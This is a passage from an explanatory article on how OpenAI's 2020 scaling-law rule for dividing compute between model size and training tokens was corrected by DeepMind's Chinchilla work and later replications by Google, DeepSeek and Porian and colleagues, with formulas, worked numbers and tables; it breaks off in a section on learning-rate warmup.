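# How rival labs and outside replicators corrected published AI scaling laws

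## What a scaling law is and how it sets the size of a training run

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a model will perform from its size, the amount of data it trains on and the computing power used to train it. Researchers obtain one by training many models, most of them small, and fitting a curve to the results. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use scaling laws mainly to decide, before an expensive training run, how big the model will be and how much text it will train on.

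Model size and the amount of training text draw on the same computing budget. A lab often knows in advance how many chips it has and how long it can use them, and it can typically train a model of the largest size only once, as Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. This paper, from DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, is usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. If a model is too big for its budget, training stops early and much of the model's capacity goes unused. If it is too small, training continues long after additional text has stopped improving it much. Either mistake is hard to notice because the lab still gets a working model, and it would need a second run of the same cost to see that the money could have bought a better one.

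### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The model's size, N, is its number of parameters. The training text is split into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and D is the number of tokens in the training run. In the web text that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI used for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), one word came to about 1.4 tokens.

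Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run, in units called FLOPs (floating-point operations). A simple count gives it fairly accurately. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how each parameter should then change takes about twice as many, so four more. Six operations per parameter per token gives

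C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this shortcut with a detailed count for six models ranging from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The detailed count was between 1 percent lower and 10 percent higher.

Loss, L, measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3, and one that always gave it one in five would have a loss of 1.6.

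Kaplan and colleagues trained models of widely different sizes and found that, when text and training time are ample, the loss is proportional to 1/N^0.076, where N is the model's size. Doubling the model's size therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.95. This is a power law, meaning that one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that a power law appears as a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. The exponent is the slope of that line, and most disagreements about scaling laws have been about slopes.

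### The loss formula and the best split

To divide a budget, a lab needs a formula that contains both N and D. The usual one, which Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, call the dominant form, comes from the Chinchilla paper:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. It is above zero because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the penalty for the model's finite size, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the penalty for training for a limited time on a limited sample of text, and it shrinks as D grows. A and B set how large the two penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they fall. The formula assumes that the model trains on each piece of text only once, so it does not cover a lab that has run short of text and has to repeat it.

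Hoffmann and colleagues fitted all five constants to their training runs and published

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Outside researchers later found problems with this fit, but it still works as an illustration. For the model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, it gives a size penalty of 0.35, a data penalty of 0.54, and a predicted loss of 2.58.

The best split, which researchers call compute-optimal, follows from a little calculus. With C fixed, N determines D, because D = C/(6N). The loss then depends on N alone:

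L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. Plotted against model size, the loss traces a valley, and the bottom is the point where the slope is zero. Differentiating with respect to N, setting the result to zero and multiplying through by N gives

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At this point a slightly larger model would lower the size penalty by exactly as much as the matching cut in text would raise the data penalty. Replacing D with C/(6N) once more and solving for N gives the best size N\* and the best number of tokens D\*:

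N\* = G × (C/6)^a, with a = β/(α+β)

D\* = (1/G) × (C/6)^b, with b = α/(α+β)

Here G is (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)), which does not change with the budget. The two exponents add up to 1 because any growth in compute has to go into either size or text. The exponent of the data penalty, β, is in the numerator in the formula for model size because if the data penalty falls quickly, a little extra text is enough to keep it down, and the lab can put most of a larger budget into parameters. If the two penalties fall equally fast, a is 0.5 and size and text grow at the same rate.

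With the published constants, the best use of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs is a model of about 0.7 billion parameters trained on 28.6 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is 2.575, compared with 2.580 for the model with 1 billion parameters. A lab can therefore miss the best size by a fair margin and increase the loss only slightly.

The size exponent a determines how fast model size grows with the budget. OpenAI's 2020 paper put it at 0.73, and DeepMind's 2022 paper put it at about 0.5. With ten times the budget, an exponent of 0.73 gives a model 10^0.73 = 5.4 times as large, trained on only 10^0.27 = 1.9 times as much text. An exponent of 0.5 increases both by a factor of 3.2. The table applies both rules to growing budgets, starting from the same small run of 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens.

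| Budget | Parameters if a = 0.73 | Tokens if a = 0.73 | Parameters if a = 0.5 | Tokens if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 billion | 20 billion |
| 10× | 5.4 billion | 37 billion | 3.2 billion | 63 billion |
| 100× | 29 billion | 69 billion | 10 billion | 200 billion |
| 1,000× | 155 billion | 129 billion | 32 billion | 632 billion |

The ratio stays at 20 tokens per parameter under the second rule, but under the first it falls to about 7 after one tenfold increase in compute and below 1 after three.

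### Fitting small runs to plan a large one

A lab trains small models, fits the law to them and extends the line to the size of the run it is planning, because each test run at that size would cost as much as the planned run itself. In one of their three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues used nine budgets, the largest 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, and projected the best model for a budget of 5.76 × 10^23, about 190 times larger. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) used models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and extended their lines to a budget about 23,000 times their largest.

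When a lab extrapolates that far, a small error in the exponent becomes a large error in the predicted model size. If the exponent is off by δ, then at a budget F times larger than the fitted ones, the predicted size is off by a factor of F^δ. An exponent that is 0.05 too high makes the model 12 percent too large when the budget grows tenfold, 41 percent too large when it grows a thousandfold, and twice the right size when it grows a millionfold. Exponents of 0.73 and 0.5 give sizes that differ by factors of 1.7, 4.9 and 24 for the same three increases. Two quite different slopes can fit the small runs almost equally well, and the difference shows only at sizes that hardly anyone can afford to test.

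Kaplan and colleagues found this sensitivity in their own results. When they extended two of their curves far enough, the loss that one predicted from compute fell below the minimum the other gave for the amount of text such a run would use. They estimated that the curves crossed at roughly 10^12 parameters, but warned that this figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, depending on the precise exponents. The line may also not be straight. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in theirs, which meant that projections from very small models differed from those based on larger ones, but they didn't account for the bend in their analysis.

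Theory is little help in choosing between slopes. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their scaling laws, which made it hard to say when to trust them. Hoffmann and colleagues cite mathematical results for simpler settings that would suggest exponents of about one half for both penalties, but their fitted values were well below that, at 0.34 and 0.28. The exponents therefore come from measurement, and an error in one goes uncorrected until someone repeats the measurement or reanalyzes the data.

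In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law research, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) found that studies differ in the equation they fit, how they fit it and how they train the models. Each of these choices can change the conclusion, including the best number of tokens per parameter. Researchers whose advice MIT News reported in September 2025 recommend starting with about five models spread across a range of sizes. They also recommend using measurements from the middle of each run as well as the end, but leaving out those from the first 10 billion tokens, which are too noisy.

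### Settings that can distort a small run

A training run has many settings besides N and D, and a value that suits a large model may make a small one perform worse. If this effect shrinks as models grow, it changes the slope of the fitted line. A few of these settings come up repeatedly in the dispute over the 2020 rule.

Papers differ on which parameters to count in N, the size of the model. The embedding layer stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the output layer, or head, turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every possible next token. The size of both layers depends on the vocabulary, so they make up a larger share of small models. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. By their formula, a model with 4 layers and a width of 256 (the length of the list it keeps for each token) has about 3 million parameters outside the embeddings,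 while the embedding table alone has nearly 13 million. A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings and 80 million in the table. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of N because this gave them cleaner trends, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. Counts that leave them out are usually labelled "non-embedding parameters"; otherwise N means the total.

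The rest concern how training proceeds. The learning rate sets how much each update changes the parameters. Warmup is the start of a run, when the learning rate climbs from near zero to its full value. The decay schedule then lowers the rate, often along a cosine curve whose length the researchers have to fix before training starts. Batch size is the number of tokens the model processes per update. With batches of half a million tokens, a run of 1 billion tokens makes only 2,000 updates, which may be too few for a small model to learn as much as it could.

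### Wasted compute

Since the valley is flat near the bottom, a bad split often raises the loss by only a few hundredths, and it is hard to tell from such a number whether the mistake matters. It is easier to judge in compute. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, define a measure that they call deadweight compute loss, borrowing from the economists' term for what a distorted price costs a market. In plainer words it is wasted compute. Take the loss that the actual run reached, find the smaller budget C_eq that would have reached the same loss with the best split, and subtract:

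wasted compute = C − C_eq

The loss formula supplies C_eq. Putting the best N and D back into it gives the lowest loss that a budget can buy,

L_best(C) = E + K/C^κ, with κ = αβ/(α+β)

where K is another constant. Setting this equal to the loss L of the actual run and solving for the budget gives

C_eq = (K/(L − E))^(1/κ)

With the published Chinchilla exponents, κ is about 0.15 and the power 1/κ is about 6.5, so small differences in loss correspond to large amounts of compute. If the part of the loss above E is 1 percent higher than it needs to be, roughly 6 percent of the compute budget is wasted.

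Suppose a lab uses 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs to train a model with 2.8 billion parameters, four times the best size, on only 7.1 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 2.655, compared with 2.575 for the best split between parameters and tokens. A model with 0.54 billion parameters trained on 21 billion tokens would also have reached 2.655, using about 6.8 × 10^19 FLOPs, so the lab wasted 43 percent of its compute. If the model had been only twice the best size, the lab would have wasted about 14 percent.

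Kaplan and colleagues had made a similar calculation in 2020 with their own formula. They found that models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needed at most about 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. Errors in the formula affect any such figure, because the "best split" used for comparison is itself an estimate.

The measure also covers only training. A smaller model takes less compute to run, so for small and medium-sized products companies often deliberately train on far more text than the compute-optimal amount. Czech and colleagues note that companies still frequently train their largest models close to the optimum, and for those models a misjudged exponent can directly waste compute.

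## OpenAI's 2020 rule and DeepMind's refit

OpenAI published its rule for dividing a training budget in January 2020, and DeepMind published a different one in March 2022. DeepMind estimated that the biggest language models of 2021 were several times too large for the compute used to train them.

### How OpenAI measured the best model size

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on WebText2, a collection of about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings. Nearly all were transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models.

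The researchers trained every model on the same schedule unless they were testing something else. Each run lasted 250,000 updates with 524,288 tokens per batch, so it processed 131 billion tokens and went through the collection almost six times. The learning rate rose for the first 3,000 updates, then fell along a cosine curve to zero at the end of the run.

The researchers avoided doing a separate set of runs for each budget by recording each model's loss throughout training and treating the loss partway through as the result of a shorter run. For any budget, they could then see which model had the lowest loss when it had used that budget up. This method assumes that a model partway through a long schedule is as good as one that has completed a short schedule. DeepMind later attributed the difference between the two rules to this assumption.

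The best sizes that they found in this way grew as C^0.88. This exponent appears only on a graph in the paper, and Porian and colleagues used it as the target when they repeated the experiment. Kaplan and colleagues did not base their advice on it because they had used the same batch size everywhere. A larger batch gives a more accurate update, but beyond a certain size the gain in accuracy is no longer worth the extra tokens. They called this the critical batch size and found that it depends on the loss L:

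B_crit ≈ 2 × 10^8 / L^4.8 tokens

At a loss of 5, the critical batch is about 90,000 tokens, so a batch of 524,288 tokens is wasteful. At a loss of 2.5, it is about 2.5 million tokens and the same batch is well within the efficient range. To remove this waste from their results, the researchers estimated the compute that each run would have needed with very small batches:

C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit)

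The correction divides compute by about 7 at a loss of 5, but only by about 1.2 at a loss of 2.5. The runs with the highest losses were mostly those with the smallest budgets, so their points moved furthest left on the graph, and the slope of the fitted line, which is the exponent, fell from 0.88 to 0.73. With ten times the compute, the best model would be 7.6 times as large under the raw exponent and 5.4 times as large under the corrected one.

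Kaplan and colleagues also estimated the exponent a second way. They fitted a formula for the loss as a function of model size and number of updates, minimized it for a fixed budget, and obtained 0.71. They took the close match between the two estimates as support for their framework. But both estimates come from largely the same runs, so a flaw in how the team trained its small models could have distorted both.

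### The advice and its caveats

Under the 2020 rule, as usually summarized, a lab with ten times the compute should use 5.5 times as many parameters and 1.8 times as many tokens. That wording is DeepMind's. Kaplan and colleagues wrote 5 times and 2 times in a graph caption, and the differences are only rounding.

The rule also called for putting nearly all the extra tokens into larger batches, which a lab can spread over more chips, rather than into more training steps. According to the fits, the number of steps should grow only as C^0.03, and the researchers thought the true exponent might be zero.

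This advice went against common practice in 2020, when researchers usually trained a model until its loss had almost stopped falling. Kaplan and colleagues recommended stopping when the loss was still about 10 percent above the level where it would settle. They calculated that, compared with a run that stops 2 percent above that level, their method uses a model 2.7 times as large but reaches the same loss with 65 percent less compute. They wrote in their discussion that "big models may be more important than big data."

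The OpenAI researchers listed several caveats in an appendix. The adjustment from 0.88 to 0.73 depends on their formula for the critical batch size, and they were not especially confident in that formula at losses far outside the range they had explored. They had tuned the learning rate but might have neglected some other setting with an important effect. Short runs might also work better with a higher learning rate, and they had not tried this on runs that stopped before the loss settled, even though their rule recommends stopping early. They had concluded that the choice of learning rate schedule was mostly irrelevant, but the comparison they plotted used a model with only 3 million parameters.

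The paper also contains a second estimate of how much text a model needs. By this estimate, a lab should increase the data about fivefold whenever it makes the model eight times as large, to keep the model from overfitting, or learning the peculiarities of its training text instead of general patterns. Tokens would then grow with compute as C^0.54, an exponent twice that of the main rule. Kaplan and colleagues noticed this conflict, which is related to the crossing curves described in the previous section. They expected their laws to fail at or before a budget of about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOPs, which they described as many orders of magnitude away. Two years later, a paper from Microsoft and NVIDIA described a model trained with about that much compute.

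### The models that followed

Hoffmann and colleagues listed the largest language models of the time in their 2022 paper. The first two columns of figures below come from their list, and the other two are calculated from it.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Best size under the 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 170 billion |
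| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 310 billion |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 320 billion |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 440 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and NVIDIA) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 650 billion |

The last column starts from 1.3 billion parameters, the best size that Kaplan and colleagues gave for a budget of 8.64 × 10^19 FLOPs, and increases it in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.73. The compute used here, C_min, is half of each model's actual compute, as their formula requires for a run at the critical batch size. The same method reproduces the figure that Hoffmann and colleagues gave for the 2020 rule at 10^21 FLOPs.

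The labs moved towards more parameters, as OpenAI had suggested, but all five models were still smaller than its rule recommended. By DeepMind's later estimate, following the rule exactly would have been a bigger mistake than the one they made.

The strongest evidence that the rule shaped these choices comes from GPT-3, which the same lab introduced four months later. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, states in a caption that OpenAI trained "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical", based on the scaling-law analysis. The caption's example is a GPT-3 model of about 3 billion parameters that took roughly as much compute to train as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million. OpenAI had enough text to train on more tokens, since it had collected almost 500 billion and used 300 billion.

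Even so, the rule does not explain why OpenAI used 300 billion tokens. OpenAI trained eight GPT-3 models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. For the smallest, that is 2,400 tokens per parameter, far more than any compute-optimal rule would suggest. The researchers wanted to see how performance changed with size alone, and a constant amount of text suited that purpose.

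Other labs then adopted similar numbers but explained their reasons less fully in their papers. AI21 Labs' *Jurassic-1 Technical Details and Evaluation* (2021) describes the company's models as inspired by GPT-3 and remarks that "size does matter". This suggests that AI21 imitated GPT-3, and so is evidence of at most an indirect influence from the rule.

Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, described Gopher and five smaller models, all of which DeepMind trained on 300 billion tokens. They cited the 2020 power laws and wrote that GPT-3 had realized the predicted gains, but they did not explain the number of tokens when they described the training. The 300 billion tokens were only 12.8 percent of the text DeepMind had collected.

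Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, justified the size of their model by the improvements that larger models had already shown. They presented it as a continuation of that trend, with a graph of model sizes over time, and did not derive it from a scaling law. They chose the learning rate by plotting the rates OpenAI had used for its GPT-3 models against model size and extending the trend. Their model had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and 10 percent fewer training tokens. For the same rise in compute, the 2020 rule would have increased the training tokens by about 30 percent.

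Hoffmann and colleagues later attributed the common figure of about 300 billion training tokens to both the 2020 rule and GPT-3's training setup. Porian and colleagues wrote that the rule had influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Apart from OpenAI's own statement, the claim that the rule had this influence rests on the judgment of researchers who were arguing against it. The claim is plausible, since GPT-3 had followed the rule and then served as a template, but the labs' own papers are also consistent with simpler motives, including competition over size.

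The Gopher paper also reported an early sign of trouble. When Rae and colleagues plotted loss against model size, the points from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters lay close to a straight line, as a power law predicts, but Gopher, at 280 billion, was noticeably off the line on many of the test texts. Rae and colleagues suggested that either the power law no longer held at that size or Gopher was under-trained.

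### DeepMind's three estimates

DeepMind published its new estimate about three months after the Gopher paper. Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and Jack Rae worked on both, so the team was correcting its own decision as well as OpenAI's rule.

DeepMind trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. Most had more than 500 million parameters, while many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million. DeepMind also matched the learning rate schedule to the planned length of each run, because a separate test had shown that a schedule more than 25 percent too long clearly raised the final loss. OpenAI had taken measurements partway through longer runs, which DeepMind argued made short runs look worse than they were. A later outside study found that this effect explained little of the discrepancy between the two labs' results, but the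 new runs were still a better basis for the estimate.

Hoffmann and colleagues analyzed their runs by three methods.

In Approach 1, DeepMind trained models of various sizes, up to about 10 billion parameters, four times each, with schedules that differed in length by up to a factor of 16. It then smoothed the loss curves and found the model with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute budgets. This resembles OpenAI's method, but the different schedule lengths make the comparison fairer. The lowest-loss points all came from the last 15 percent of their runs, when the learning rate had already fallen most of the way. A power law fitted to these points gave an exponent of 0.50 for both model size and tokens.

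In Approach 2, DeepMind fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, and trained models of many sizes at each one. For each budget, they fitted a parabola using only the loss at the end of each run, and took its lowest point as the best model size. The nine lowest points gave a size exponent of 0.49.

The researchers repeated this method on two other collections of text, using four budgets for each. They obtained 0.50 on C4, a set of cleaned-up web pages, and 0.53 on computer code from GitHub. The near-equal split was therefore not specific to DeepMind's main data, although that data included text from both collections.

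**Approach 3** fitted the loss formula from the previous section to the final losses from the first two approaches. The researchers searched for the five constants that gave the smallest mismatch, measured with the Huber loss, which gives outliers less influence than squared error does. Because such a search can settle on a poor solution, they repeated it from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result, which gave a size exponent of 0.46. Other researchers later found faults in this fit and smaller ones in Approach 2, but neither problem makes the 2020 rule correct.

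The team estimated its uncertainty by refitting each method 100 times to random samples of 80 percent of the data. The middle 80 percent of the results fell between 0.488 and 0.502 for Approach 1 and between 0.462 and 0.534 for Approach 2. OpenAI's 0.73 is far outside both ranges. Approaches 1 and 2 agree closely even though they rely on different features of the data. Approach 3 reuses runs from the other two, so the three methods are not fully independent.

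All three approaches implied that existing models were too large, but their estimates differed. For Gopher's budget, the optimum was 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens under Approach 1, but only 40 billion parameters under Approach 3. The gap widens with further extrapolation. A trillion-parameter model would need 21 trillion tokens under Approach 1, 27 trillion under Approach 2 and 94 trillion under Approach 3.

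Applied to the models in the table above, the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter would have turned GPT-3's budget into a model with 51 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG's into one with 85 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model as large as GPT-3 should train on about 4 trillion tokens, roughly 13 times as many as OpenAI had used. (A table in their paper gives 3.7 trillion and the text gives 4.2 trillion.)

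DeepMind also compared the two rules on a small scale. At 10^21 FLOPs, the 2020 rule gives an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and Approach 1 gives 2.86 billion. DeepMind trained one model close to each size, with the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. This is a single pair of runs, but the two models differed in little besides size and amount of training text.

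### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind's larger test was Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters (70 billion) and was trained on nearly five times as many tokens (1.4 trillion). It kept Gopher's 80 layers but halved their width. Hoffmann and colleagues describe the two training budgets as the same, but by the 6 × N × D approximation, Chinchilla used about 17 percent more compute.

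The percentages of correct answers in the table come from their paper. The benchmarks are standard sets of test questions, and a dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Benchmark | Chinchilla | Gopher | GPT-3 | Megatron-Turing NLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6 | 60.0 | 43.9 | – |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1 | 54.4 | – | – |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 82.3 | 71.6 | 46.8 | 47.9 |
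| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 77.4 | 74.5 | 76.2 | 76.6 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, 64 examples in the prompt) | 35.5 | 28.2 | 29.9 | – |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 74.9 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 82.0 |

On MMLU, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. It also did worse on four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. The gains were largest in reading comprehension and factual knowledge, and small or absent on some tests of common sense. The RACE-h scores for GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG are not comparable with Chinchilla's and Gopher's because their developers used a different prompt format.

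Chinchilla also predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of books, code, papers and web pages. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, Hoffmann and colleagues reported a perplexity of 7.16 for Chinchilla and 7.75 for Gopher. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, and lower is better. Rae and colleagues had reported 8.12 for Gopher on WikiText-103 and 7.75 on a different dataset, so Hoffmann and colleagues may have copied the wrong figure and understated the improvement.

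These results are strong evidence that Gopher had too many parameters and too little training data for its compute budget. Chinchilla also beat Megatron-Turing NLG on most of the tests they had in common, with less than a seventh of the parameters and about a third less compute. Because Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size, it is also much cheaper to run.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of size and data, however, because DeepMind changed several other things at the same time:

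- **Optimizer.** The optimizer is the procedure that turns measured errors into parameter updates. Gopher used one called Adam and Chinchilla a variant called AdamW. In tests on models with 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters, AdamW gave better results, although it overtook Adam only about 80 percent of the way through training.
- **Numerical precision.** During Chinchilla's training, DeepMind kept a more precise copy of the parameters. Rae and colleagues had found that Gopher's low-precision method lost some performance.
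- **Tokenizer.** The tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. DeepMind modified Gopher's version slightly, leaving about 94 percent of the tokens the same, and found that the change helped with mathematics and chemistry.
- **Data mix.** Both models used the same collection, but Chinchilla's training drew slightly more on books and code and less on web pages and Wikipedia.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new optimizer and the higher precision together on a model with 680 million parameters, where the new setup clearly outperformed Gopher's. They did not measure how much these changes contributed to the full-size model's 7.6-point gain on MMLU. Training on more text also raises the chance that some test passages were in the training data. The researchers acknowledged this risk for the text-prediction results and put more weight on benchmarks such as MMLU, where they considered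 the risk smaller.

DeepMind had only two comparable large runs, with none at intermediate scales, and trained Chinchilla only once. Two runs can show that 280 billion parameters was too many, but not which size was best. Approach 3 had recommended 40 billion parameters for this budget, but DeepMind never trained a model of that size. The result therefore fits an exponent of 0.46 about as well as one of 0.50. The evidence for near-equal scaling comes mainly from the 400 smaller runs, which had a more uniform setup. Chinchilla confirmed the direction of their prediction at a far larger budget.

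Hoffmann and colleagues also cautioned that, because of the bend in their fitted line, their recommended model sizes might still be too large. Another limit they named was that their smaller runs never repeated any text, while Chinchilla went through its Wikipedia data 3.4 times and its main set of web pages 1.24 times.

### Later fits by Google and DeepSeek

Google repeated the measurement for PaLM 2, a family of language models that it released in May 2023. The *PaLM 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a version of Approach 2 with four budgets, from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOPs. Google's researchers let the learning rate decay fully in every run and fitted a parabola at each budget. They concluded, as DeepMind had, that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Google and DeepMind had the same parent company and merged their AI research groups shortly before the report appeared, so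 this check was less independent than a rival's would have been.

The Google team cautioned that such a fit finds the split with the lowest loss, which does not always give the most useful model. At the largest budget, the model with the lowest loss had about 9 billion parameters, but one with nearly 15 billion did slightly better on practical tasks.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no connection to either lab, provided more independent confirmation. *DeepSeek LLM* (2024) tested eight compute budgets from 10^17 to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, with about ten ways of splitting each between model size and training tokens. It measured model size by the compute needed per token, leaving out the vocabulary layers but including the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which the usual parameter count misses. On the company's then-current training data, the best model size by this measure grew as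 C^0.524 and the number of tokens as C^0.476.

They then repeated the fit on two other collections and found that the best split depended on the data:

| Training data | Size exponent | Model growth for 1,000× compute | Token growth for 1,000× compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's earlier data | 0.450 | 22× | 45× |
| DeepSeek's current data | 0.524 | 37× | 27× |
| OpenWebText2 | 0.578 | 54× | 18× |

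The DeepSeek researchers judged the current data to be better than the earlier data, and OpenWebText2, a smaller and more carefully processed collection, to be the best of the three. They concluded that a lab with higher-quality text should put a larger share of any additional compute into model size. They tentatively suggested that clear, logical text is easier to predict after enough training, so the model benefits more from extra capacity than from extra examples.

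Three collections are weak evidence for a general law about quality, especially since the researchers ranked them by their own judgment. Porian and colleagues also used OpenWebText2 and, after correcting the problems they found in the 2020 method, obtained an exponent of 0.518, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.54. DeepSeek's 0.578 lies outside that range. The two teams counted model size differently and used different training settings, so quality may not explain all the variation in DeepSeek's table. A lab can reasonably conclude from the table that 0.5 is an approximation and that it should refit the law when it changes its data.

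DeepSeek's researchers suggested that differences in data quality might explain why earlier studies disagreed. But data quality can explain only a small part of the dispute between OpenAI and DeepMind. DeepSeek and Porian et al. both found exponents far below OpenAI's 0.73 on OpenWebText2, which closely resembles the text OpenAI used in 2020.

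## Why the 2020 fit came out wrong

Alongside its refit, DeepMind attributed OpenAI's mistake mainly to the learning rate schedule. OpenAI had taken its figures for short runs from early in much longer ones, when the learning rate was still high. A model usually improves as the rate comes down, so Hoffmann and colleagues argued that OpenAI had overstated the loss of short runs and underestimated how well training on less text works. They wrote that this "eventually contributes" to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

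The evidence was the test mentioned in the previous section, in which schedules much longer than the run raised the final loss. This confirms the first half of the argument, but it doesn't show that the schedules changed the exponent. If an overlong schedule adds the same amount to the loss of every model at a given budget, the curve of loss against model size moves up, but its lowest point stays at the same model size. The exponent changes only if the penalty differs between model sizes and that difference varies with the budget. DeepMind did not test whether the penalty varied in this way.

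### Repeating OpenAI's experiment

Porian and colleagues, most of them at Tel Aviv University and the University of Washington, tested it in 2024. They first reproduced OpenAI's answer, then removed the suspected causes one at a time, refitting the exponent after each change. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in over 900 runs. Their 12 compute budgets doubled at each step, from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.56 × 10^19 FLOPs. At each budget they plotted loss against model size and found the lowest point of the curve, much as in DeepMind's Approach 2.

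For the reproduction, they copied OpenAI's batch size, warmup, decay schedule and way of counting parameters, but their models used a newer design based on Meta's Llama. They still obtained exponents of 0.835 on RefinedWeb, a collection of about 600 billion tokens of web text, and 0.864 on OpenWebText2, compared with OpenAI's uncorrected figure of 0.88.

The table gives their results on RefinedWeb. The third column shows the value from extending each fitted line to DeepMind's compute budget for Chinchilla, and the last column follows from C ≈ 6 × N × D.

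| Setup | Size exponent (95% interval) | Best size at Chinchilla's budget | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's settings and parameter count | 0.835 (0.82–0.85) | 3 trillion | 0.01 |
| Output layer counted | 0.706 (0.69–0.72) | 787 billion | 0.16 |
| Warmup also shortened | 0.602 (0.59–0.62) | 292 billion | 1.1 |
| Decay also matched to each run | 0.571 (0.56–0.59) | 183 billion | 2.9 |
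| Output layer counted, short warmup, tuned optimizer, constant learning rate | 0.497 (0.49–0.50) | 77 billion | 17 |

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters. The recommended model shrinks by a factor of about 40 from the top row to the bottom row, although the data and the model design stay the same. The same five setups gave 0.864, 0.699, 0.603, 0.574 and 0.518 on OpenWebText2.

### The output layer

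OpenAI estimated compute from a parameter count that left out the vocabulary layers. Omitting the embedding table doesn't distort the estimate, because the model only looks up one row of it per token. But the output layer takes a lot of compute, because the model uses its whole matrix for every prediction. Porian and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have overlooked this compute because its models used one shared matrix for both layers.

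The omission matters most in small models. In the smallest model Porian and colleagues trained, the output layer holds 4.8 million of the 5.2 million parameters they counted, so OpenAI's method would miss 94 percent of the compute. It would miss 42 percent in their 57-million-parameter model and 8 percent in their largest.

Leaving out the output layer steepens the fitted line in two ways. First, it divides a small model's recorded size and compute by the same factor. This moves the model's point down and to the left along a slope of 1, which is steeper than the true slope, while the points for large models hardly move. Second, small models get extra, uncounted training at any recorded compute budget, so the model that comes out best at the low end of the range is smaller than it should be. Counting the output layer lowered the exponent from 0.835 to 0.706.

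### The warmup

OpenAI's 3,000-update warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens. A model with 10 million parameters needs about 200 million tokens under the Chinchilla rule, so it would have finished training when the learning rate had reached only about an eighth of its full value.

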